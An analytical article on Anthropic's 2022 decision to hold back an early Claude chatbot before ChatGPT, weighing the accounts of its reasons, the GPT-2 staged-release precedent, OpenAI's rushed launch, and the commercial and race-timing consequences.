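# Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude before ChatGPT, and the dispute over its promise not to advance the AI frontier

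## Anthropic, the AI frontier and the fear of starting a race

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so to write new text. In the summer of 2022 the company had a working version of Claude but kept it in-house, partly, by its own later account, because it feared setting off a race. Its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, presenting it as better than its competitors' models. Several people, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, said Anthropic had led them to expect that it would not push the frontier of AI capability. People have since disputed what the company promised, to whom, and what "the frontier" means.

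### The founders and their first investors

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, which developed the GPT series of language models. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, when it was a non-profit, and ran both its safety team and a team that studied scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them on more data. His sister Daniela Amodei joined in 2018 and became vice-president of safety and policy. After disagreements with OpenAI's leadership over how to build AI, the two left in December 2020 with Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, and started Anthropic four weeks later. Other colleagues followed, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) put the total at eleven.

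The founders set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Willison (2026) quotes the earliest certificate of incorporation, which gives that purpose as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. So developing advanced AI was part of the plan from the start, and the clause contains nothing about how fast to do it.

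Anthropic raised its first outside money in May 2021, in a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Anthropic (2021) listed Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (The Financial Express, 2026) dates the next round, of $580 million, to April 2022. Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and Tallinn invested again. Bankman-Fried's $500 million made up most of the round but bought non-voting shares, The New Indian Express reports. After FTX collapsed, that stake was sold for $884 million to repay the exchange's customers.

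These investors appear again later as witnesses, because part of the evidence about Anthropic's alleged promise is what backers remember. Conversations between founders and backers often leave no written record.

### The frontier, and four ways to speed a race

The capability frontier is the level of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. The public frontier counts only released models. When a laboratory has an unreleased model stronger than any on the market, the difference is an overhang, a word Dario Amodei has used for Anthropic's position in 2022.

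Race dynamics occur when one firm's progress or release leads others to move faster and spend less time on safety. A laboratory can contribute by training a stronger model, publishing the method, giving a demonstration or releasing a product. Rivals learn something different from each, and all four happened at OpenAI while Anthropic's founders worked there.

Training a model reveals little to rivals until staff talk or the company announces it. But training uses up scarce resources, and every later step depends on it. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how Amodei insisted on using ten thousand Nvidia chips at once for GPT-3, at a time when researchers called a model large if it had needed a few dozen.

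Publishing a method lets other laboratories use it. In January 2020 four of Anthropic's later founders (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei) co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which related a language model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Any laboratory with enough money could now estimate how much better a larger model would perform.

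A demonstration can matter even if very few people see it. Hao recounts that in April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2. Gates had been the holdout at Microsoft over investing in OpenAI, and the demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

Releasing a product shows customers, and therefore rivals' managers, what the technology can do. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers through a programming interface in June 2020. According to Hao, DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, moved more resources into language models, while leaders at Google and Facebook refused their researchers' requests to do the same.

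The distinction affects what a promise about the frontier could mean. A company that promises not to release a leading model can still train one, so it gives up much less than a company that promises not to train one.

### Why a safety company wanted large models

Anthropic's founders set up a company to build advanced AI even though they thought it could be very dangerous. Their case for doing so starts from the observation that, although average performance improves fairly smoothly as models grow, particular abilities and failures can appear abruptly. Work on small models will not reveal a failure that appears only in large ones. When it announced its 2022 funding round, Anthropic wrote that its analysis of such sudden changes "demonstrates the need for studying safety issues at scale", and Amodei said the company would examine how capabilities and safety problems emerge unpredictably in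 large systems.

Some safety methods also need a capable model. At OpenAI, Amodei's team had developed a way of training systems on human judgements of their behaviour, and had first tried it on a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values.

Developing large models is also expensive. Anthropic intended the $580 million for "large-scale experimental infrastructure". Investors can pay for a few generations of models, but each tends to cost more than the last, and eventually a company needs either revenue or much richer backers. Anthropic's 2021 announcement already included plans to deploy its work. It gave the company's goal as research advances that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which it would then deploy, though Amodei expected to concentrate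 on research "in the immediate term". The Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) also quotes him telling TIME that he hoped Anthropic's existence would make other organisations more like it, and rivals have little reason to imitate a laboratory that has fallen far behind them.

So the safety case depends on training large models, using them to raise money, and eventually selling them, all of which put pressure on rivals to move faster. If they do, everyone has less time to find and fix the failures that large models reveal, and safety research may lose more time than it gained. Secrecy reduces the damage, but it also prevents other laboratories from checking or adopting new safety methods, and a model that nobody can use earns no money.

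How bad this trade is depends a lot on what rivals would have done anyway. If another company would have built the same model a few months later, going first does little harm. Hao concluded otherwise about OpenAI. She reported that neither Chinese firms nor the rest of Silicon Valley put unlimited sums into scaling until OpenAI had shown that it was worthwhile. Her conclusion cannot be checked directly, because it concerns what would have happened without OpenAI, but it counts against the view that the race would have come at the same speed regardless.

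The argument from research also depends on how near the frontier a safety laboratory has to be. A model slightly weaker than the best one probably shows most of the same failures, so the argument supports staying close to the frontier much better than it supports leading. Revenue and influence are stronger reasons to lead, because customers prefer the leader and imitators copy it.

### GPT-2, the earlier case of holding a model back

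Three of the future founders had already taken part in withholding a model, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and credited seven people for the post, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and was trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage with paragraphs of coherent text, but even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

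OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, samples of the output and a much smaller version of the model. It said people might misuse the full model to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It did not mention a race between companies, but it made an argument about time that resembles the later one. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field longer to discuss the consequences.

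OpenAI adopted a schedule only afterwards, in May. Under what it called staged release, it would publish larger and larger versions, pausing after each to study the effects.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI made available |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Small model, sampling code, paper, samples |
| May | 355 million | Medium model, outputs of all four sizes, part of the training text; larger versions to selected partners only |
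| 20 August | 774 million | Third model, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Full model, with code and weights |

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. For almost nine months, OpenAI had a best version of GPT-2 that the public could not use, which would now be called an overhang. At the start, the public had a model about 8% of the size of OpenAI's largest.

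*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, presents the pauses as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI reported that when partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The full model's small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

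Critics had objected from the first week. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and poorly funded academics and did little to stop malicious people from replicating it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing up its claims.

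Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for publishing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, lose most of their force once everyone knows what they can do. He therefore thought that keeping GPT-2 secret would protect nobody and would damage a research culture that depends on shared code. He accepted a short delay before publishing a deceptive technology if the developer committed to a date, which OpenAI had not done in February.

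The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Amanda Askell, who later joined Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, both then at OpenAI, defended the decision. They told VentureBeat that they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones.

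Later events partly supported both sides. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one pair of independent researchers put the computing cost of their copy at about $50,000. This supports Anandkumar's point about replication, and is unsurprising because OpenAI had published the paper and the samples. Yet none of those groups had publicly released a full-size model by then. The company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had explicitly copied the staged approach. This restraint about release lasted a few months and did not extend to training. That summer Nvidia trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, and by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2.

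OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full version. That is limited evidence, because the public had only had the smaller versions until then, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding fits either a model that was never very dangerous or a delay that worked. Staged release still has supporters, but it depends on keeping the withheld model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

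According to Hao, Amodei concluded from the GPT-2 warnings that larger models might well be more dangerous, but that OpenAI should still build them as fast as possible and not release them immediately, to lengthen its lead. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but the company's leaders sided with Amodei. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI began offering access to it in June 2020, and Amodei left six months later.

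## The 2022 decision not to release Claude

By the middle of 2022 Anthropic had a chatbot that impressed its own staff, but the company did not release it to the public until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who have described the decision agree on this but differ on when the model was ready and why Anthropic waited.

The decision became part of Anthropic's reputation. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo reported that many people in the AI-safety community took it as a signal that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. How strong that signal is depends on Anthropic's reasons, since a company with nothing ready to sell would have behaved the same way.

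### The model and its testers

Claude grew out of research that Anthropic partly published. In April 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the company released *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which explained how to turn a language model that merely continues text into an assistant that answers requests. The method descended from one that Amodei's team at OpenAI had tried on simulated backflips.

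It worked in a loop. Contract workers chatted with the model, which offered two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers then trained a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices by giving every reply a score. If two replies A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

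1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 73%. Finally the researchers adjusted the language model to produce replies with high scores, subtracting a penalty if it drifted too far from its original behaviour. Conversations with the improved model gave them fresh comparisons, and they repeated the cycle about once a week.

The largest model in that paper had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3. Anthropic did not publish Claude's size, so it is unclear whether Claude was a tuned version of that model or a larger one.

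Anthropic also put many of the workers' comparisons online for other researchers. So of the four ways a laboratory can speed a race (training, publishing, demonstrating and releasing), Anthropic held back mainly on the last two. Rivals probably learned little from the paper, since OpenAI had described a similar method for its own models earlier that year. Their managers would have learned much more from a popular product.

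The other training method associated with Claude is Constitutional AI. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, explained that Anthropic gives the model a written list of principles, then uses another model to judge how well it follows them and to correct it. Some of the principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Apple's terms of service. Among other things, the researchers wanted to make assistants less evasive, because training on human judgements of harm had tended to produce ones that avoided difficult questions instead of explaining why they would not help. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so the work must have overlapped with the months in which the company was holding Claude back. It is unclear how much of the work went into the model that existed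 that summer.

Few people could use Claude in 2022. Staff had access, and testers could message a "friends and family" version in Slack. Some companies got access later. According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), a handful of partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, had been testing Claude for months when Anthropic formally introduced it in March 2023.

Because access widened gradually, the release date is slightly unclear. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (July 2023) says Anthropic made Claude public "last year", which conflicts with the March 2023 launch. The reporter may have been counting the early outside testers, who were using some version of Claude before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. The same article notes that only users Anthropic had approved could try the first Claude, while Claude 2, released on 11 July 2023, was open to the general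 public.

The 2022 model is hard to compare with the first ChatGPT. Perrigo wrote that Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before and that the team was in awe of it, and he called ChatGPT "a similar product". Vox also described Claude as very similar to OpenAI's GPT models. Roose found that Claude worked roughly as well as ChatGPT, with slightly stronger guardrails, but he tested a mid-2023 version, which is weak evidence about a model from a year earlier. The two 2022 systems may have been roughly equal, but none of these writers compared them directly.

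### Accounts given between 2023 and 2026

Roose, who spent several weeks at Anthropic before the launch of Claude 2, wrote that the company had built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT and never released it publicly "because employees feared how it might be misused". He did not mention a race as the reason. Anthropic had written in March 2023 that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before deploying it.

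A year later Perrigo gave a fuller account, after three days at the company's headquarters and a two-hour interview with Amodei. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 staff and had just finished training Claude. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and chose to do more internal safety testing. According to Perrigo, Amodei also wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

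Ben Mann, an engineer whom Roose lists among Anthropic's co-founders, spoke about the decision in 2025. He said that a version of Claude existed in March 2022 and that the company had feared "too much acceleration".

Amodei discussed the decision again in February 2026 on the podcast of Nikhil Kamath, a co-founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha (transcript in The Singju Post's *People by WTF*, 2026). Kamath suggested that people distrust executives who claim to be doing good, and that Anthropic might do better to be open about seeking profit. Amodei replied that people should judge the company by its actions, and gave the 2022 decision as his first example. He said Anthropic had an early Claude before ChatGPT but was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic waited until another company had released a chatbot,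 and then felt free to release its own.

In November 2026, Singh wrote that employees had debated on Slack whether to release the model. Some wanted to wait because they feared that a successful release would lead other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots with less testing. According to Singh, Amodei shared that fear enough to hold Claude back. Singh named no sources for this account and did not describe anyone's arguments for release, so it is more a plausible retelling than independent evidence.

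| Published | Source of the account | When Claude existed | Reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Roose, after weeks at the company | Months before ChatGPT | Employees feared misuse |
| 2024 | Perrigo, after interviewing Amodei | Summer 2022 | More internal safety testing, and avoiding a race |
| 2025 | Ben Mann | March 2022 | "Too much acceleration" |
| February 2026 | Amodei, as transcribed by The Singju Post | 2022, before ChatGPT | An arms race, with too little time to build safely |
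| November 2026 | Singh, naming no sources | Summer 2022 | Rivals would hurry and test less |

Mann's and Perrigo's dates could both be right. A developer first trains a language model on text and then tunes it into an assistant, and Anthropic was repeating the tuning about once a week, so Perrigo may have been describing a later and better version than Mann was. The April 2022 paper confirms that the company had some kind of conversational assistant by early spring, which makes Mann's date believable. The delay before ChatGPT was about three months counting from Perrigo's date for the decision, or eight months or more counting from Mann's March version.

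Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang". NDTV took him to mean that Anthropic briefly had an edge, but he also said that a couple of other companies, which he did not name, could see the power of the models. On that description, several companies shared the overhang. It could happen only once because any one of them could end it for the rest by releasing a chatbot, and after that, holding back another chatbot could not prevent the surprise.

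### Fear of the model and fear of the race

Anthropic's stated reasons fall into two groups, which call for different decisions. If it feared misuse, or harm that its testers had not yet found, it should have kept testing and released Claude when the results were satisfactory, whatever its rivals did. If it feared starting a race, more testing would not have helped, and it should have waited until somebody else released a comparable chatbot.

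Neither reason on its own explains what Anthropic did after 30 November 2022. If concern about a race had been the only obstacle, the company could have opened Claude to the public in December. Instead it took three and a half months to launch for approved customers and more than seven to launch for the public. Amodei's 2026 account, in which Anthropic could release its model once the arms race had begun, is therefore incomplete. Perrigo's account fits the dates better because it includes the testing.

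Roose's reporting also suggests that the testing was more than a pretext. In 2023, despite the race and strong commercial reasons to hurry, Anthropic still took months to release Claude 2, partly because its red-teamers, the staff who attack a model to find its faults, kept finding new ways it could be dangerous. Amodei told Roose that he always worried the company's testing had missed a dangerous fault. This evidence dates from a year after the decision, but the company's habits were probably not new.

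The evidence that Anthropic held Claude back for fear of a race is mostly testimony. Mann and Amodei both gave that reason, and Perrigo's profile mentions it alongside the testing. These accounts are not independent, since they come largely from people at one company who had discussed the matter for years. The emphasis has also changed. Misuse is the reason in Roose's 2023 article, while the arms race is the main reason in Amodei's 2026 remarks. Once ChatGPT had set off a race, anybody who had worried about one would naturally remember that worry best. Amodei was also telling the story as proof of the company's sincerity, which favours a simple version. The fear of a race may still have been a real reason, and the company could easily have had both fears at once.

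Documents from 2022 would be better evidence than any interview. The April paper shows that Anthropic had the technology, and that month's funding announcement shows how it planned to spend its money, but neither explains the decision made that summer. If the Slack discussion happened as Singh describes, the messages would show which worry people raised first and whether anyone argued for release.

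Unlike OpenAI, which announced in 2019 that it was withholding GPT-2, Anthropic did not announce that it was holding back Claude. Kamath's listing for the episode describes the model as "secretly withheld", while Amodei said on the podcast that the decision was public and well documented. Both descriptions are fair, since the decision was private in 2022 and became public later. Silence was sensible for a company that feared a race, because announcing a powerful chatbot would have done some of the same damage as releasing it. But it also kept outsiders from examining Anthropic's reasons at the time, the way critics had examined OpenAI's.

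Silence also limits the comparison Amodei offered Perrigo, the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. In the chatbot version, two laboratories each have an unreleased model. If both wait, both have time for testing. If one releases, it takes the market and the other falls behind, and if both release, they race. Amodei argued that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones, and said he wanted to change the incentives so that nobody faced the dilemma.

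The prisoner's dilemma shows why waiting put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but the real case differed in two ways. Prisoners choose without seeing each other's choice, whereas Anthropic could respond to a rival's release. By waiting it lost a head start, which turned out to be large, but it could still enter the market. Cooperation also usually depends on each side knowing that the other is holding back, and Anthropic had made no public commitment for OpenAI to match. If there is any truth to the later rumour that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT because it had heard about Anthropic's chatbot, partial knowledge did more harm than either full secrecy or an open agreement would have.

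There was also a safety argument for going first. Amodei told Roose in 2023 that if Anthropic never shipped anything, it might solve the safety problems, but the models people were using would not be the safe ones. The same reasoning favored releasing Claude in the summer of 2022, because the first chatbot most people used would then have come from the company that worried most about harm. Amodei could answer that he was defending a release into an existing market, which is different from creating one. That answer holds only if the market would not have appeared almost immediately anyway, and nobody at Anthropic could have been sure of that when several companies had similar models.

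### Practical reasons to wait

Anthropic was a young company and might also have kept Claude back because it was unable to launch it. Possible obstacles include the state of the product, the supply of computing power, and the lack of a consumer business.

There are good signs that the product was unfinished. The 2022 testers used Claude through Slack, and Roose found engineers still finishing a ChatGPT-style interface, code-named Project Hatch, in mid-2023. Even then, he described Claude as "an unusually jumpy chatbot" that often seemed scared to say anything, and it lectured him when he tried to make it misbehave. That resembles the evasiveness that Anthropic's researchers had been trying to train away in 2022, and the company may well have thought that Claude needed more work.

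Mann, however, told Roose that his first conversation with Claude had left him "blown away" by how intelligent and empathetic it was. A chat window is also easy to build, so if Anthropic had badly wanted to release Claude in August 2022, the missing interface would probably have delayed it by weeks. The tuning is a more serious obstacle, but it overlaps with the safety testing that Perrigo described. The two may be impossible to separate, because making a model refuse the right requests, and only those, is both safety work and product work.

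Computing power was a constraint. Chips that are answering a chatbot's users can't be used for training or research at the same time. Anthropic had earmarked the money from its April 2022 funding round for experimental infrastructure, and its large cloud partnership came later. According to The Financial Express, Amazon made its first commitment, of up to $4 billion, in September 2023, and its cloud business became Anthropic's main training partner. Shortly before the launch of Claude 2, Roose heard staff discussing what would happen if a surge of new users overwhelmed the company's servers. By then Anthropic had about 160 employees, roughly three times as many as in the summer of 2022.

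A shortage of chips is a good reason not to offer a free chatbot to millions of people, but a company short of chips can still release a model to a limited number of users. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to selected developers in 2020, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude in March 2023. Anthropic could have done this in the summer of 2022, and a small commercial release would have brought in some revenue.

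The collapse of FTX, whose founder had led the April round, does not explain the delay either. Anthropic decided to wait in the summer of 2022, and FTX did not go bankrupt until that November, nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared. The bankruptcy may have made Anthropic more careful with money in the following months, but none of the accounts above gives it as a reason for the delay.

Some evidence from before the decision suggests that Anthropic lacked a consumer business. In 2021 Amodei planned to put research first, and the company's staff of about 50, presumably mostly researchers, had little capacity for customer support, moderation or billing. In the 2026 interview he told Kamath that "Anthropic is an enterprise company" whose job is to serve other companies. If that had already been the plan in 2022, releasing a public chatbot would not have been an obvious step, and holding one back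 would have been less of a sacrifice.

But in the same interview Amodei said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" by waiting, which makes sense only if a consumer lead had been within its reach. The focus on business customers may be partly a result of the delay. In Singh's account, after ChatGPT had given the public a good reason to go to OpenAI, Anthropic took Claude to places where people already worked, such as Notion. If the company came to prefer business customers after losing the consumer market, that preference cannot explain why it initially stayed out of that market.

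The practical obstacles explain why the 2023 launch was slow and narrow better than they explain why there was no launch in 2022. Anthropic could have offered Claude to a few hundred developers in the summer of 2022 with the staff, chips and interface it had. But someone worried about a race would have avoided even a limited release, because rival laboratories would have heard about it within days.

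A wish to protect a competitive lead would also have given Anthropic reason to hold Claude back. Releasing a laboratory's best model shows its rivals what is possible, and by Hao's account, Amodei had favoured delaying releases at OpenAI to lengthen that company's lead. None of the accounts of 2022 gives a competitive lead as the reason, and Amodei's remark that other companies could already see the power of the models suggests that Anthropic had little lead to protect. Still, outsiders cannot easily tell this motive from a wish to avoid a race, and someone who thinks safety-minded people should be in front may not separate the two sharply either.

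## What the delay bought and what it cost after ChatGPT appeared

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, 104 days later. Amodei later said that "probably the world gained a few months" from the wait, as NDTV quotes him, and that waiting lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Both claims depend on guesses about when a race would have begun if Anthropic had released first, and when OpenAI would have released a chatbot if it had never heard of Claude.

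### From ChatGPT to Claude

Anthropic widened access to Claude slowly after ChatGPT appeared. By then, as Singh points out, keeping the model private could do little to slow OpenAI, but Anthropic could still choose who used Claude and learn from watching them. Its testers had quite different uses for a chatbot, since Notion makes software for organising work, Quora runs a question-and-answer site, and DuckDuckGo runs a search engine. They had been testing Claude for months by March, so they must have started by January.

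OpenAI released GPT-4 on the day Claude launched, and Google released its chatbot, Bard, a week later. According to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to deploy their own systems. The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the competition "a race to the bottom". Claude's launch probably added little to that competition, since Anthropic was offering a weaker model than GPT-4, and only to customers it had approved.

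### Why OpenAI hurried

OpenAI had not planned to release a chatbot that November. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reported that mid-month an executive told staff to release one, free to the public, in two weeks. The order confused some of them because the company had been working towards GPT-4 all year. According to Roose's sources, some executives feared that a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. Roose did not say which rival they had in mind.

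Hao names Anthropic in her book, *Empire of AI*. She writes that OpenAI's executives launched ChatGPT ahead of GPT-4 because of a rumour inside the company that Anthropic was testing a chatbot and would soon release it. She adds that Anthropic had no imminent release planned. If so, OpenAI was right that Anthropic had a chatbot but wrong to expect its release soon.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a version of a Reuters investigation, gives the most detailed account. Four people familiar with the matter said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ordered employees to produce a chatbot as quickly as possible after hearing the rumours. Some employees had already been working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI had considered launching the assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. Then, one of the four said,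 "we got to ship this in two weeks".

A weaker version of the story circulated on internet forums. One commenter, discussing Anthropic's strategy after Claude's launch, believed that word of the model's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. He put the chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration at about 30%. Another replied that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic despite Anthropic's restraint, and that releasing ChatGPT was still OpenAI's decision.

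In a retrospective reproduced by techyes (2024), people who worked on ChatGPT described the timing differently. They recalled debating whether to build a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, until Schulman argued for keeping it general. They considered the launch risky because chatbots were unfashionable in machine learning and had no successful precedent. Facebook had also just withdrawn Galactica, a model that produced false research. Some colleagues wanted to wait, and GPT-4 was a good reason to.

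That account and the rumour could both be true. If the team disagreed about waiting, fear of a competitor could have decided the question, and people celebrating a product's anniversary have little reason to dwell on that. The evidence for the rumour is stronger than it was in 2023, but all of it is anonymous, and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people as Hao. Both companies declined to comment to Reuters on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman did not respond.

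The rumour probably affected the release date, but the claim that it caused OpenAI to build a chatbot is much weaker, because OpenAI was already working on one.

The decision was also made too quickly for some of the people who might have questioned it to weigh in. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. When an anonymous poster attacked her for saying so, Marcus took her side in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. If she is right, the board had no chance to consider whether the launch might start a race.

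### How many months the world gained

Keeping a model secret delays a race only as long as rivals do not know about it and none of them is about to release something similar. The delay also does little good unless somebody uses the extra time.

Mann said that a version of Claude existed in March 2022. If Anthropic had released it on the first day of that month, it would have beaten ChatGPT by 274 days, or about nine months. This is a generous upper bound, because it assumes that Anthropic could have released the model as soon as it existed. The lead would be shorter by Perrigo's account, in which Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer, and shorter still after allowing time for testing. Anthropic took 104 days to launch Claude after ChatGPT appeared, when it had strong reasons to hurry, so 104 days is a reasonable guide to how long the work would have taken in 2022.

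| Assumption about a 2022 release | Claude appears | Days before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mann's version, released at once | 1 March | 274 |
| Release at the start of the summer | 1 June | 182 |
| Release at the end of the summer | 31 August | 91 |
| Launch work starts on 1 June and takes 104 days | 13 September | 78 |
| Launch work starts on 31 August and takes 104 days | 13 December | 0 |

Amodei's "few months" falls inside this range. The last row is probably too harsh, because testers were already using Claude and a determined company might have launched faster. The first row is almost certainly too generous.

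The table also rests on the assumption that a Claude launch would have set off the same race as ChatGPT, which is doubtful. ChatGPT was free and open to almost anyone, whereas the first public version of Claude was for approved customers. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-3 in 2020 had stirred DeepMind but not the leaders of Google and Facebook. A limited release of Claude in September 2022 might have had a similarly mixed effect, in which case the number of days overstates what waiting gained.

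If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its assistant with GPT-4 in March, the leak brought the race forward by up to 104 days. Had Anthropic kept its secret completely, waiting from 1 June would have delayed the race by 286 days, so the leak cut the delay by more than a third. The effect may have been smaller, because OpenAI had only considered the March date and might have released earlier for other reasons.

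Whether Anthropic delayed the race therefore depends on the comparison. Amodei compares what happened with a world in which Anthropic released Claude in 2022, and by that measure the world probably gained some time. A critic could compare it with a world in which Anthropic had never built a chatbot. There would then have been no rumour, and the race might have started in March 2023, so Anthropic may have brought it forward by about three months. Amodei could reply that other laboratories already had similar models, and that one of them would have alarmed OpenAI sooner or later.

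There is less evidence that anyone outside Anthropic used the time. The company did safety research, including the work on Constitutional AI that it published in December. Unlike with GPT-2, governments, universities and the public could not prepare for Claude because they did not know it existed. Anthropic's silence did not slow training either, since OpenAI worked on GPT-4 throughout 2022.

Anthropic has since made a similar point about pauses in general. Lawfare quotes its view that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. In 2022, few people knew there was an issue to deliberate about.

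Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the public race by two or three months, and the development of stronger models by little or nothing. The delay to the public race could be zero if Anthropic would have needed until December to launch anyway, or closer to six months if it could have released a popular chatbot in June.

### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei told Kamath that holding Claude back was "very commercially expensive", and later events are consistent with that. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic spent about three years catching up. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Financial Express' summary of the company's IPO filing.

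Anthropic's revenue then rose to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026) reports that 80% of the 2026 figure came from customers who pay according to how much they use the models. About 250 customers paid $10 million or more. OpenAI, by contrast, still sells mainly to consumers, through subscriptions and advertising. One analyst quoted in the article thought that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI earlier in the year and stayed ahead.

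The loss was therefore large in the consumer market and, so far, temporary for the company as a whole. It is harder to say how much of the loss came from the 2022 decision. Anthropic was too small that summer to serve millions of users. OpenAI had far more computing power and could have responded to an early Claude with its own chatbot, perhaps within weeks, so Anthropic might not have kept its lead.

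Avoiding a race explains only part of the delay, because ChatGPT had already started one 223 days before Claude opened to the general public in July 2023. Any customers Anthropic lost during those months were not lost because of its restraint in 2022. Later events also widened the gap with OpenAI. Around the end of 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

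Waiting may even have helped Anthropic commercially. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that choose when to deploy a risky AI system. When going first is valuable, firms may deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. But firms may also wait too long, in order to learn for free from a rival's experiment. In early 2023 Anthropic could watch millions of people use and misuse ChatGPT at OpenAI's expense. None of the accounts of the delay gives this as a motive, but it offset some of what Anthropic lost by waiting.

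Amodei also had a reason to stress the cost of the delay when he spoke to Kamath, since a larger sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity. Three researchers, including one who sat on OpenAI's board, had made a similar argument in 2023.

### The delay as a costly signal

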